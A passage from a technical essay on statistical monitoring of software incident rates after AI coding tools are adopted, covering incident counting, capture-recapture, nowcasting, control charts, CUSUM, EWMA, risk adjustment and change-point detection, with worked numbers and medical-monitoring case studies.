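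Incidents need to be defined consistently, which is difficult even for regulators with legal thresholds. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major technology incidents at EU financial firms. One firm applied the criteria differently, which inflated the total for an entire sector, and a single failure at a shared supplier could appear as dozens of incidents because every affected bank had to report it. The supervisors warn that the number of incidents "per se is not a risk indicator". A company should define an incident by measurable harm and specify how to count one fault that affects several services. If it must change the severity rules, it can classify incidents under both the old and new rules for a quarter and use the ratio between the two counts to connect the two series.

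If the classification rules have changed, or staff have gradually begun to apply them differently, blind reclassification can make old and new incident reports comparable again. Someone removes dates, names and any mention of AI from the reports, shuffles them, and gives them to reviewers who assign severity using one written set of rules. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) used a version of this method on a developer's own log of failures by AI coding agents. One AI model summarised and labelled each failure, then a second assigned it to one of ten categories without seeing the first model's labels. The developer also checked 30 resolved entries by hand. Because the second model worked from the first one's summaries, a mistake in a summary could cause errors in both models' labels. Where possible, two reviewers should read the original reports. Some disagreement between them is normal.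 Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averages 0.65 for a widely used hospital review method.

Reclassification cannot bring back incidents that nobody wrote down.

### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

Capture-recapture estimates how many incidents appear in none of the records. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

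Suppose the company has 60 incidents in its tickets and 50 in its automatic records, with 30 in both. The tickets contain 30 of the 50 automatic ones, or 60%. If they also contain 60% of all incidents, then 60 tickets imply a total of 100:

N = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The two lists together contain 80 different incidents, so about 20 appear in neither. Chance alone gives the estimate a standard deviation of nearly 8.

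*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) cites a review of the two assumptions that fail most often, which are that the lists are independent and that every incident is equally easy to catch. Neither assumption holds for software. Large failures tend to reach both lists, and in many companies an alert opens a ticket automatically. Each of these increases the overlap between the lists, which lowers the estimated number of incidents.

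For example, suppose the company really had 140 incidents, 40 large and 100 small. Tickets cover 80% of the large ones and 28% of the small ones, while automatic records cover 75% and 20%. Even if the lists are independent within each size, they contain 60 and 50 incidents, with about 30 in common. These are the same numbers as before, so the formula again gives 100, which is 40 too few.

*Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) compared failures on operators' status pages with those on a site where users report outages. Four of GitHub's five major failures and two of the four at Amazon's cloud platform appeared in both sources, but many minor failures on the status pages matched no user report.

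Estimating large and small incidents separately removes this bias in the example, but the estimate for small incidents would then depend on only about six that appear on both lists. A third list, such as customer complaints, lets analysts model how the lists depend on each other. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems in this way to estimate how many deadly incidents none of them recorded.

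The estimate can also be too high. If agents repair whatever the automatic monitoring detects, people may never open tickets for those incidents, so fewer incidents appear in both records. Careless matching has the same effect. An analyst who fails to match five of the 30 shared incidents will estimate a total of 120.

A company can test its method for estimating unreported incidents by hiding some that it knows about. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) relabelled 25%, 50% or 75% of confirmed collisions with animals as other crashes, then compared the estimated gap with the known one. If the method uses the overlap between two lists of incidents, deleting tickets at random is too easy a test, because the ticket list and the overlap shrink in proportion and the estimate stays about the same. Deleting half of the tickets for small incidents is more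 realistic. In the example, this lowers the estimate from 100 to about 86, even though the system has not changed.

### Records that arrive late

Some incidents are recorded only weeks after they happen. This delay adds to the time between a faulty change and the failure it causes, and it can be very long in public databases. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found an average reporting delay of 170 days for 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles. Waiting for complete paperwork has a similar effect. The European supervisors left out about 15% of the major incidents that firms notified in 2025 because no final report had arrived by 5 February 2026.

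Nowcasting scales up recent incident counts to allow for records that arrive late, as the company did earlier for late failures. Suppose the company normally creates half of its incident records by the end of the week in which the incident happened, 80% a week later and 95% a week after that.

| Week of incident | Recorded so far | Share normally recorded by now | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
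| This week | 8 | 50% | 16 |
| Last week | 13 | 80% | about 16 |
| Two weeks ago | 15 | 95% | about 16 |

Read without the correction, the second column looks like a rapid improvement.

The method estimates only how many incidents will eventually be recorded, so it misses those that never are. It also fails when the recording delay changes. Suppose automated ticket writing raises the share of incidents recorded in the first week from 50% to 80%. This week's count becomes about 13, the old correction doubles it to 26, and the company sees a 60% rise that did not happen. If overworked staff file reports later than usual, the method underestimates the number of incidents.

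To notice a change in how quickly incidents are recorded, the company needs the date each incident happened and the date it was recorded. It should compare periods by, for example, the share of incidents recorded within seven days, and count only incidents that happened at least two months ago. The average delay for all recent incidents would look too short because the ones reported slowly are not yet in the records.

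### How far reporting would have to move

Even after these checks, the company won't know its reporting probability exactly, but it can calculate what that probability would have to be for its conclusion to be wrong. To do this, it multiplies the old reporting probability by the ratio of recorded rates and divides by the assumed ratio of true rates. The table assumes that the company recorded 80% of incidents before AI tools.

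| Change in recorded failure rate | Reporting now, if the true rate is unchanged | Reporting now, if the true rate is up 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up 30% | 104% (impossible) | 80% |
| Up 20% | 96% | 74% |
| Up 10% | 88% | 68% |
| No change | 80% | 61.5% |
| Down 10% | 72% | 55% |
| Down 20% | 64% | 49% |

A recorded rise of 30% is too large for better reporting to explain, provided the company has removed duplicate and false tickets and has enough data to rule out chance. A rise of 10% is much weaker evidence, because automated ticket writing could plausibly lift reporting from 80% to 88%. A flat recorded rate could hide all of case B only if reporting fell by more than 18 percentage points. That is a large drop, but it could happen in a department with about twice as many incidents and no extra staff.

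The first row is uncertain because its 80% baseline reporting rate is an estimate, and the audit's range for it was 68% to 92%. If the true rate was 68%, an improvement to 88% would account for the entire 30% rise. Reading all 400 flagged deployments instead of 100 would remove the sampling error behind that range. At half an hour each, the remaining 300 would take one engineer about four weeks.

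## Control charts for weekly incident data

A company that counts incidents consistently and corrects for missing and late records still has to decide which weeks to respond to. Factories had the same problem with defective parts, and in the 1920s Walter Shewhart, a physicist and engineer at Bell Laboratories, devised the control chart to address it. The chart plots a measurement over time, with a line at its average and a limit on either side. Only a point outside the limits is a reason to look for a cause, even if other weeks felt terrible.

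### Ordinary and special variation

*Bristol, Shipman, and clinical governance* (Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues, 2001) explains Shewhart's idea with signatures. Mohammed signed five times under the same conditions, and the signatures differ slightly. Ranking them from best to worst would be pointless, because one process produced all five. Making them more alike would mean changing how Mohammed writes. A sixth signature looks clearly different because a co-author forged it. Shewhart attributed ordinary variation, like that among the five, to "common causes" and variation like the sixth signature's to "special causes".

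At a company that averages 10 incidents a week, a week with 15 is usually ordinary variation. Each of the 15 incidents has a cause, but the causes probably won't explain why this week was worse than the last. To have fewer such weeks, the company must improve something that affects every week, such as its tests. Harm from a newly introduced AI tool would instead be special variation.

Someone reading a control chart can search for a special cause when there is none, or dismiss a real one as noise. Shewhart set the limits at three standard deviations from the average, partly from theory and partly because that worked in practice. Mohammed and colleagues warn against narrowing them to two in health care, where the person closest to a failure tends to be blamed for it. A company that has just adopted AI tools may similarly blame whoever merged the last AI-written change.

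### A chart for the failure rate

The number of deployments varies from week to week, so the company should plot incidents per deployment. The usual chart for this is the u-chart. The centre line u is the total number of incidents in the baseline divided by the total number of deployments. In a 26-week baseline with 13,000 deployments and 260 incidents, u is 2%. For a week with n deployments, the limits are

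u ± 3 × √(u / n)

With 800 deployments, the square root is 0.5%, so the limits are 0.5% and 3.5%. They move as the volume changes:

| Deployments in the week | Lower limit | Upper limit | Incidents needed for an upper signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.1% | 3.9% | 20 |
| 800 | 0.5% | 3.5% | 29 |
| 1,200 | 0.8% | 3.2% | 39 |

The u-chart solves the problem in case A, where a fixed limit on the raw count raised an alarm even though the code had not become riskier. On the u-chart, 16 incidents from 800 deployments fall on the centre line.

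The u-chart assumes that incident counts follow a Poisson distribution, which allows one deployment to cause several incidents. If the company only records whether each deployment failed, it should use a p-chart, whose limits are p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n). At a failure rate of 2% and 800 deployments, the choice hardly matters because both charts have limits of about 0.5% and 3.5%. It matters more for common events. If 20% of pull requests need rework, the p-chart's limits are about 11% closer to the centre line than the u-chart's.

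### When the baseline varies too much

Both charts assume that chance alone moves the count. If incidents cluster, or if the underlying risk drifts from week to week for ordinary reasons, the limits are too narrow. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* gives an extreme example, the weekly share of emergency patients in England seen within four hours. With about 279,000 patients a week, the p-chart's limits are only 0.12 percentage points either side of roughly 95%. Over twenty weeks the share ranged from 94.6% to 96.2%, and many weeks fell outside the limits, although nothing unusual seems to have happened.

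David Laney, a quality engineer, published a correction in 2002. Laney (2006), in *Improved Control Charts for Attributes*, summarises the reasoning with a remark by the statistician Don Wheeler: "Why assume the variation when you can measure it?" The company first expresses each baseline week as a z-score, its distance from the centre line divided by √(u / n). It then averages the absolute differences between successive z-scores and divides by 1.128, which turns an average difference into a standard deviation. The result, σz, multiplies the width of the limits:

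u ± 3 × σz × √(u / n)

Suppose eight baseline weeks with 500 deployments each have 10, 4, 8, 15, 17, 8, 6 and 12 incidents. Eight weeks are too few for real use but keep the sums short. The absolute differences between consecutive weeks average 5.14 incidents. Dividing by the Poisson standard deviation of 3.16 gives 1.63, and dividing that by 1.128 gives a σz of 1.44. This raises the upper limit for a week with 800 deployments from 3.5% to about 4.2%, so it takes 34 incidents to exceed the limit instead of 29.

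If the spread really is 44% wider than Poisson, an uncorrected chart gives a false signal about every 38 weeks instead of every 457. The corrected chart gives one roughly every 180 weeks, but takes about half a year to signal in case B. When the data are not overdispersed, σz is close to 1 and the correction changes almost nothing, so there is little reason not to use it. Laney notes that for purely binomial data the corrected chart is identical to the ordinary p-chart.

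The correction treats all variation between baseline weeks as ordinary, including variation caused by real problems. If the two worst baseline weeks came from one faulty shared library that engineers have since fixed, the company should exclude those weeks and note the exclusion on the chart.

### Why three-sigma limits are slow

Even when the counts are Poisson, the u-chart is slow to detect the kind of shift AI tools might cause. In case B, incidents average 20.8 a week, and the chart signals only when a week has 29 or more. The chance of that is about 5% a week, so the average wait for a signal is about 20 weeks, and the first quarter has an even chance of passing without one. By the twentieth week, the added risk per change has caused about 96 incidents.

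The chart makes up for this by giving few false signals, on average one about every 457 weeks on the upper side. Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017) point out in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* that run lengths are highly skewed, so more than half of false signals come sooner than the average. For an average of 457 weeks, the median is about 317 weeks, and the chance of a false signal in the first year is 11%.

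The chart is slow because it tests each week separately. Three weeks with 24 incidents each are much stronger evidence than one, but none of them crosses the limit. Supplementary "runs rules" partly fix this. A common one signals after eight consecutive points above the centre line. Adding it to the three-sigma limit cuts the average wait in case B to about 12 weeks, with a false signal about every 350 weeks.

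### Adding up small excesses

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, uses all the recent weeks. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial inspection. Each week the company updates a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the number of incidents in week t, and k is a reference value a little above the normal average. Weeks with more than k incidents raise the running total S, and weeks with fewer lower it, but never below zero. Without that floor, a long run of good weeks could take S far below zero and delay the signal when reliability later got worse. The chart signals when S passes a threshold.

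The best k lies halfway between the normal average and the average the company wants to detect. According to *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), this choice detects that shift with the shortest delay of any chart with the same false alarm rate. For a rise from 16 to 20.8 incidents a week, k is 18.4. In the following example, the failure rate rises to case B's level at the start of week 3.

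| Week | Incidents | Incidents minus 18.4 | Running total S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21 | +2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 13 | −5.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 19 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 24 | +5.6 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 17 | −1.4 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 23 | +4.6 | 9.4 |
| 7 | 20 | +1.6 | 11.0 |
| 8 | 22 | +3.6 | 14.6 |
| 9 | 21 | +2.6 | 17.2 |

With a threshold of 16, the chart signals in week 9, seven weeks after the shift. With a threshold of 12, it signals a week earlier. The worst week had 24 incidents, well below the 29 needed for a signal on the u-chart.

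To choose a threshold, the company needs the average run length both with and without a shift. David Siegmund's approximation gives both:

average run length ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

Δ is the average weekly change in the total before the floor applies, in standard deviations, and b is the threshold in standard deviations plus 1.166. The standard deviation is 4 incidents, so a threshold of 16 gives b = 16 / 4 + 1.166 = 5.166. With no shift, Δ = (16 − 18.4) / 4 = −0.6, and the formula gives about 670 weeks between false signals. In case B, Δ is +0.6 and the delay is about 7 weeks.

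The formula assumes a normal distribution, but Poisson counts are skewed. Very bad weeks are more common than the normal curve predicts, so false signals are more frequent than the formula suggests. Allowing for the skew reduces the 670 weeks to roughly 430.

| Rule | Weeks between false signals | Weeks to signal in case B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One week above two standard deviations | 45 | 5 |
| One week above three standard deviations | 457 | 20 |
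| The same, or eight weeks in a row above average | 350 | 12 |
| CUSUM, threshold 12 | 198 by the formula, roughly 140 with skew | 5.6 |
| CUSUM, threshold 16 | 670 by the formula, roughly 430 with skew | 7 |

The CUSUM with a threshold of 16 gives about as many false signals as the three-sigma chart and takes about a third as long to detect case B. The company could also use both thresholds, having someone read the recent incident reports at 12 and starting a formal investigation at 16.

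When the number of deployments varies, k should vary with it. Here k is 2.3% of the week's deployments, which is 18.4 for 800 deployments and 11.5 for 500. A large permanent change in deployment volume also requires a new threshold.

Overdispersion hurts a CUSUM's performance even more than a u-chart's. With the σz of 1.44 from the earlier example, a threshold of 16 would produce a false signal about every 64 weeks. To restore the interval to 670 weeks, the company would have to raise the threshold to about 31, which would increase the detection delay in case B to about 13 weeks. Measuring σz is therefore the most important step in setting up the chart.

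These delays start from the week an incident enters the data, so a company that waits four weeks to compare changes at the same age has to add four weeks to each delay. It can also run a second, faster chart that counts incidents by date of failure.

### Charts with a fading memory

The exponentially weighted moving average chart, or EWMA, also combines evidence from several weeks. Each new value is a weighted average of this week's count and the previous value:

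z(t) = λ × x(t) + (1 − λ) × z(t−1)

If λ is 0.2, this week has a weight of 20%, last week 16%, the week before 12.8%, and so on. The standard deviation of z settles at √(λ / (2 − λ)) times that of a single week. Here that is a third of 4, or 1.33 incidents, so the three-sigma limits are 12 and 20. In case B, the average path of z climbs from 16 and reaches 20 after about eight weeks, so the chart is nearly as fast as the CUSUM. Its advantage is that it is easier to read. Most people can't interpret a CUSUM of 9.4, but a z of 19 means that the company has recently had about 19 incidents a week.

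Neuburger and colleagues compared the EWMA and CUSUM charts with the p-chart, after adjusting all three to give similar rates of false alarms. When the rate of a bad outcome rose from 1% to 3%, the p-chart needed 600 patients on average to signal, the EWMA 350 and the CUSUM 320. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the p-chart needed 1,000, the EWMA 990 and the CUSUM 750. They used runs rules to help the p-chart, so the comparison did not put it at an unfair disadvantage. In one hospital's data on deaths after bowel cancer surgery, the CUSUM signalled in month 9, the EWMA in month 12 and the p-chart in month 13.

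A company with a few hundred deployments a week and a failure rate near 2% is close to these conditions. It is sensible to use the CUSUM to trigger alarms and to show managers the u-chart or the EWMA.

### Adjusting for the difficulty of the work

A change in the mix of work can set off a false signal or hide a real deterioration. Surgeons have the same problem with patients. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, solved it by giving each operation a score that depends on the patient's risk beforehand. If p is that risk and the chart is looking for a rise in the odds of death by a factor R, the scores are

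- log(R / (1 − p + Rp)) if the patient dies
- −log(1 − p + Rp) if the patient survives

The chart keeps a running total of these scores, which again cannot fall below zero. A death adds more to the total if the patient was low-risk, and a survival subtracts more if the patient was high-risk.

Steiner and colleagues applied the method to 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998. They used data from the first two years to estimate the effect of risk, and the predicted chance of death ranged from 2.5% to 86%. They ran charts for the later years with and without the adjustment. Trainee surgeons' patients died in 2.5% of cases, compared with 6.6% across the centre, and the unadjusted chart signalled in 1995 that the trainees were performing unusually well. An experienced surgeon's unadjusted chart signalled a problem at the end of 1994. Both signals disappeared after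 adjustment, because the trainees had been given simple cases while the experienced surgeon had taken hard ones.

The choice of score also affects how quickly a chart detects a change. Steiner and colleagues compared their score with a simpler one, observed deaths minus expected deaths. With both charts set to give a false alarm every 9,600 patients, their chart took an average of 215 patients to detect a doubling of the odds of death, while the simpler one took 485.

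The invented company can do something similar with weekly totals by setting k from the number of incidents it expects for each week's mix of work. In the earlier example, where routine changes had grown to 60% of the work, it should have expected 13.6 incidents a week but had 16. To look for a 30% rise, it sets k at 1.15 times 13.6, or about 15.6. The average of 16 then raises the CUSUM by about 0.4 a week, and the chart signals after about 20 weeks. With k at 18.4, the company would probably never notice the extra incidents.

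People can game the risk adjustment. Steiner and colleagues note that their risk score leaves out some risk factors, such as the technical difficulty of the coronary arteries. If the score included them, a surgeon who rated them too high, knowingly or not, would always seem to do better than predicted. An engineer who can label a change "difficult" after it has failed can do the same, so the label should come from a fixed rule, such as which service the change touches.

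### Rare, severe incidents

Weekly charts work poorly for severe incidents because there are so few of them. At 800 deployments a week and a rate of 0.1%, the company averages 0.8 severe incidents a week, and nearly half of all weeks have none. An alternative is to plot the gap between incidents. A g-chart counts the deployments between one severe incident and the next, and a time-between-events chart counts the days. The gap in days shrinks as deployments increase, even if each change is as safe as before. It averages 14 days at 500 deployments a week and under 9 days at 800.

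G-charts are bad at detecting an increase in severe incidents. The average gap between incidents is about 1,000 deployments and so is the standard deviation, which puts the three-sigma lower limit below zero, so no gap can be short enough to trigger a signal. Neuburger and colleagues found the same problem for every increase they tested. The g-chart is more useful for checking whether a remedy has worked. If the company tightens its reviews and then goes more than about 6,900 deployments (nearly nine weeks) without a severe incident, reliability has probably improved, because a gap that long occurs by chance only once in a thousand.

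To detect a deterioration, the company can count how many deployments it takes to accumulate five severe incidents, which is 5,000 on average. If the chart signals whenever five incidents occur within 1,280 deployments, each group of five has a 1% chance of a false signal, or about one false signal every 12 years. A doubling of the severe incident rate then takes about 27 weeks to detect. A CUSUM designed to detect the same doubling would take about half as long, roughly a quarter of a year, with the same rate of false signals. No other chart could shorten that delay much, because the company has so few severe incidents.

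### A test on two medical scandals

Running a control chart on the records of a known disaster shows when it would have raised the alarm. This is a better test than using invented data, on which charts usually look good. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) did this for two British scandals. One was the high death rate among babies after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, with data from 1984 to 1995. The other was Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered more than 200 patients. The Shipman data covered deaths among patients aged 65 and over between 1979 and 1997.

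Their test is similar to the CUSUM and adds up the same kind of risk-adjusted scores, but it has a lower boundary as well as an upper one. Performance is accepted as normal if the total reaches the lower boundary. For Bristol, the test could have raised an alarm after the publication of the 1991 national register of heart surgery. Outside action on the hospital came only in 1998, according to Mohammed and colleagues. For Shipman, the test could have raised an alarm in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the death rate used for comparison. As a check, the researchers ran the test on a team of heart surgeons in London and found no significant deviation.

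The twelve-year gap between the two Shipman dates is the most useful number for a company. The same deaths would have triggered an alarm either 13 years before his arrest or only one year before it, depending on decisions made before choosing a chart. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) places the earlier date at the end of 1985, just before the death of Shipman's 65th victim. The public inquiry identified 260 confirmed or probable victims, so nearly 200 died later. But Spiegelhalter and Best call detection that early only theoretical, because nobody had data on the death rates of family doctors at the time. The researchers also already knew about the murders when they chose their boundaries and comparisons, so the test shows what a good chart could have done rather than what a typical monitor would have done.

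Mohammed and colleagues used Shewhart charts to examine the same scandals. They found Bristol inside the limits in 1984–87 and 1988–90, and above them only in 1991–95. Shipman's death rate for older women was above the limit in 1993 and from 1995 to 1998. These charts treated each period separately, so they did not show evidence accumulating across periods.

### Setting the baseline

The formulas so far take the normal failure rate as known, but the company has to estimate it. A 26-week baseline with 260 incidents has a standard error of about 6%. If the estimate is one standard error too low, the company sets k at about 17.3 instead of 18.4, and by Siegmund's approximation the CUSUM gives a false signal about every 110 weeks instead of every 670. If the estimate is one standard error too high, the delay in case B grows from 7 weeks to nearly 12. A full year of baseline data, with 520 incidents,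 reduces the standard error to about 4%. One year is a reasonable minimum for a company of this size, provided its systems and its rules for recording incidents stayed much the same throughout.

An unusually good baseline period makes ordinary results look like deterioration for years afterwards. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how the English health service set hospitals targets for reducing MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, from a single baseline year. Taunton and Somerset had 37 cases the year before, 23 in the baseline year, and then 40, 41 and 38. It missed its target in three of the next four years, but most of its apparent deterioration was a return to its usual level. A company that judges AI tools against its calmest recent quarter will have the same problem.

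Seasonal changes can also look like a lasting shift in the incident rate. Suppose heavier traffic raises incidents by 20% in November and December, from 16 a week to 19.2. The CUSUM then climbs by 0.8 a week. At that rate it would signal after about 15 weeks on average, so it will signal in some Decembers even though the increase lasts only two months. Using a different expected count for each season fixes this, but estimating those counts takes at least two years of data. With a shorter history, the company can mark the known busy periods on the chart and be more skeptical of signals during them.

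Bad weeks may also follow each other. One fragile release can cause trouble for a month, and tired engineers make more mistakes. According to *Is the answer to everything Gaussian?* (2018), this kind of dependence can make the estimated standard deviation too small. Laney's correction is especially vulnerable because it relies on the differences between neighbouring weeks, which shrink when those weeks are similar. If the correlation between successive weeks is 0.4, the limits are about 23% too narrow, and about one week in a hundred lies above the upper limit by chance, compared with one in 740 for independent normal data. Comparing the estimate from neighbouring weeks with the ordinary standard deviation of the whole baseline will reveal the problem, because the ordinary standard deviation will be clearly larger.

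When the counts are clustered, seasonal and correlated all at once, no formula gives a trustworthy threshold. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024) provides software that calculates run lengths for several kinds of chart, but only for independent, normally distributed data. Simulation is more flexible. The company can draw random blocks of four or five successive weeks from its baseline, join them into a long artificial history with no shift in it, and run the CUSUM on that history. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how often a given threshold produces false signals. The company can then raise every count in the artificial history by 30% to measure how long the chart takes to signal an increase of that size.

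### Many teams, many charts

If forty teams each keep a chart that gives a false signal every 457 weeks on average, the company gets one about every 11 weeks. If each team charts five measures, the company gets one about every two weeks. Some of these false signals will come after a team adopts AI, and somebody will cite the chart as evidence that AI increased the team's incidents.

The 2012 paper by Spiegelhalter and colleagues describes a system that English hospital regulators could use to scan about 200,000 CUSUM charts at once, covering roughly 1,200 patient groups at each of 160 hospital trusts. With so many charts, avoiding every false alarm would mean missing most real problems, so the regulators controlled the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of signals that are false. They found that allowing each chart a false-alarm probability of about one in a thousand generally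 kept that share below 10%. After they merged the smallest patient groups, about 30 alerts a quarter remained.

A company can roughly estimate the false discovery rate by comparing the number of signals with the number expected by chance. In the regulators' MRSA data, 16 of 168 trusts had changes outside the 95% limits, while chance alone would produce about 8. So roughly half of the 16 signals were probably false, but the chart doesn't show which ones.

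Staff then checked each alert by hand. Of 85 alerts in the year to July 2008, the regulator pursued 42 with the hospital concerned. But an innocent explanation can also be wrong. The Mid Staffordshire hospital trust triggered repeated alerts from mid-2007 and blamed the way it coded its records. An investigation that began in March 2008 found sustained excess deaths and many organisational failures. If an engineering team blames every signal on new ticketing software, someone should audit its records once before anyone accepts that explanation.

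Spiegelhalter and Best describe a pilot scheme that monitored death rates among the patients of 1,009 family doctors. Between 1993 and 1999, the charts signalled for 12 doctors, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. The software equivalent of those 11 is probably the team that looks after the oldest payment system.

Splitting the data by team also makes each chart slower to detect a change. A team with 20 deployments a week expects 0.4 incidents a week, and a CUSUM with a false signal every 457 weeks would take over a year and a half to detect a 30% rise. If AI tools make changes slightly riskier everywhere, only the company-wide chart will show it in reasonable time. Team charts are useful for detecting large local problems, such as one team's failure rate tripling.

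### When to redraw the limits

Steiner and colleagues warn that constantly updating the baseline with recent data can hide small, gradual changes in performance. Suppose the failure rate rises steadily from 2% to 2.6% over a year, and the company compares each week with the average of the previous twelve. Weekly incidents rise by about 0.09 each week, so each new week exceeds its comparison by only 0.6 incidents on average, which is far too few to notice. By the end of the year, the average excess over the original baseline is 4.8 incidents a week.

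The safe default is to freeze the baseline from before the AI tools and keep it on the chart. There are three good reasons to draw a new one. First, the company may have changed how it records incidents, in which case it can use the ratio from a period of double classification to rescale the old line. Second, it may have deliberately accepted a higher level. In case A, for example, a manager might decide that 16 incidents a week is acceptable in return for 60% more deployments, and redraw the weekly chart around 16 but leave the per-deployment chart unchanged. Third, reliability may have improved. If the failure rate falls to 1.6% and the centre line stays at 2%, the whole improvement could disappear without a signal. Steiner and colleagues therefore run a second CUSUM that looks for improvement, and they re-estimate the baseline when it signals.

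A period of higher incident numbers is not a good reason to redraw the control limits, because a lasting deterioration would look the same. Whoever redraws them should record the date, the cause and the name of the person who accepted the new level, and leave the old centre line visible.

A signal by itself doesn't justify a new baseline. After investigating, the company resets the CUSUM to zero and keeps the same k. If it believes it has fixed the problem but isn't sure, it can restart the CUSUM at half the threshold instead, so that a failed fix produces a second signal sooner.

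## Finding a shift whose date is unknown

To set up a CUSUM, a company has to choose the size of rise it wants to catch, and a signal doesn't directly give the date of the shift. With AI tools, the company knows neither. Engineers adopt the tools over months, their changes can take weeks to fail, and the failure rate might rise by 5% or by half. Change-point methods estimate both the size and the date from the data. (A change point is a moment at which the process that produces the data changes.)

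Online detection tests the data so far every week and raises an alarm if it finds a shift. Retrospective analysis estimates from a finished stretch of data when, if ever, the process changed. Retrospective analysis is usually more accurate because it can use data from the weeks after a shift, but a company worried about harm doesn't want to wait for that data.

### Testing every possible start date

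The generalised likelihood ratio compares two explanations of the recent counts: the rate is still at its baseline, or it moved to some new level in some past week. It tries every starting week, and for each one it uses the new level that fits best. If the baseline average is a and the last n weeks average m, which is higher than a, the log-likelihood ratio is

n × [m ln(m/a) − (m − a)]

The company computes this for every starting week, takes the largest value and raises an alarm if that value passes a threshold. The nine weeks in the earlier CUSUM example had 21, 13, 19, 24, 17, 23, 20, 22 and 21 incidents, against a baseline of 16. The true shift came at the start of week 3.

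| Possible first week of the shift | Average since then | Log-likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20.0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 19.9 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 21.2 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 21.5 | 3.4 |

With a threshold of about 4.6, which gives roughly one false alarm every 200 weeks, the method signals in week 9. It estimates that the shift came in week 3 and raised the average to 20.9, which is very close to the truth. A CUSUM tuned to the right size of shift would signal slightly sooner, because it doesn't have to estimate the size.

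Searching every window takes little computation for weekly counts but a lot for a fast stream. *Poisson-FOCuS* (Ward, Dilillo and colleagues, 2022) presents a search efficient enough to run on the very limited computers of small satellites that look for gamma-ray bursts. Earlier algorithms for detecting these bursts checked only a fixed grid of window lengths. *gridcp* (2026), a Python package, includes a Poisson detector of this kind, which a company could run on error counts that arrive every second. The user has to supply an estimate of the normal rate, so an error in that estimate still affects the results.

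### Updating the probability of a change

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, keep a probability for every possible answer to the question of how long ago the last change happened. They call this time the run length. The user supplies a hazard rate, which is the chance that a change happens in any given week, and a prior distribution for the rate that follows a change. Each week the method goes through four steps:

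1. For each possible run length, calculate how probable this week's count was, given only the data since that run began. This is the predictive probability.
2. Multiply it by the probability that the run length had before.
3. Move a share of each product, equal to the hazard rate, to a new run of length zero. The rest stays with the old run, which is now one week longer.
4. Divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to one, and update each run's estimate of the incident rate.

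Suppose only two runs are plausible. The long one has a probability of 90% and averages 16 incidents a week. The short one has a probability of 10%, began four weeks ago and has had 86 incidents. This week there are 24 incidents. The probability of that count is 1.4% under the long run and 5.7% under the short one, given a prior for new rates with a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 4. This raises the short run's probability from 10% to about 30%. A second week with 24 incidents would raise it to about 65%.

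If the hazard rate is constant, the probability of run length zero equals that rate, however bad the week was. An alarm should therefore use the probability that the current run is short, such as the probability that it began after the company bought its AI licences.

The hazard rate strongly affects the result. In the nine-week example, the probability that the rate changed during those weeks is about 27% with a hazard of one in 200 and roughly 60% with a hazard of one in 50. Most companies don't know how often their reliability changes, so they should treat the result as a score and set the alarm threshold by running the method on simulated stable data.

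### How soon any method can signal

Gary Lorden, a statistician at Caltech, proved in 1971 that there is a limit to how quickly any method can detect a shift. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, give it to first order as

delay ≈ ln(average weeks between false alarms) / information gained per week

The information is the average amount by which the log-likelihood ratio grows each week after the shift. For a Poisson count whose average rises from a to b, it is b ln(b/a) − (b − a). In case B, where incidents rise from 16 to 20.8 a week, it is 0.657. With one false alarm every 200 weeks, the delay is ln(200) / 0.657, or about 8 weeks.

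| Shift in weekly average | Information per week | First-order limit | CUSUM tuned to this shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All incidents, 16 to 20.8 | 0.657 | about 8 weeks | about 6 weeks |
| Severe incidents, 0.8 to 1.04 | 0.033 | about 160 weeks | about 40 weeks |
| Severe incidents, 0.8 to 1.6 | 0.309 | about 17 weeks | about 10 weeks |

The CUSUM appears to beat the limit because the formula is exact only as the time between false alarms approaches infinity. At 200 weeks between false alarms, the formula gives a rough estimate that overstates the delay. The estimate is especially rough for a small shift in rare events.

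A signal within the 40 weeks in the second row would also be weak evidence, because with a false alarm every 200 weeks on average, the chance of one in any 40 weeks is about 18%. If the company accepted a false alarm only every 2,000 weeks, the tuned CUSUM would take nearly 100 weeks to signal. Either way, the company can't detect a 30% increase in severe incidents within a quarter by tracking those incidents alone.

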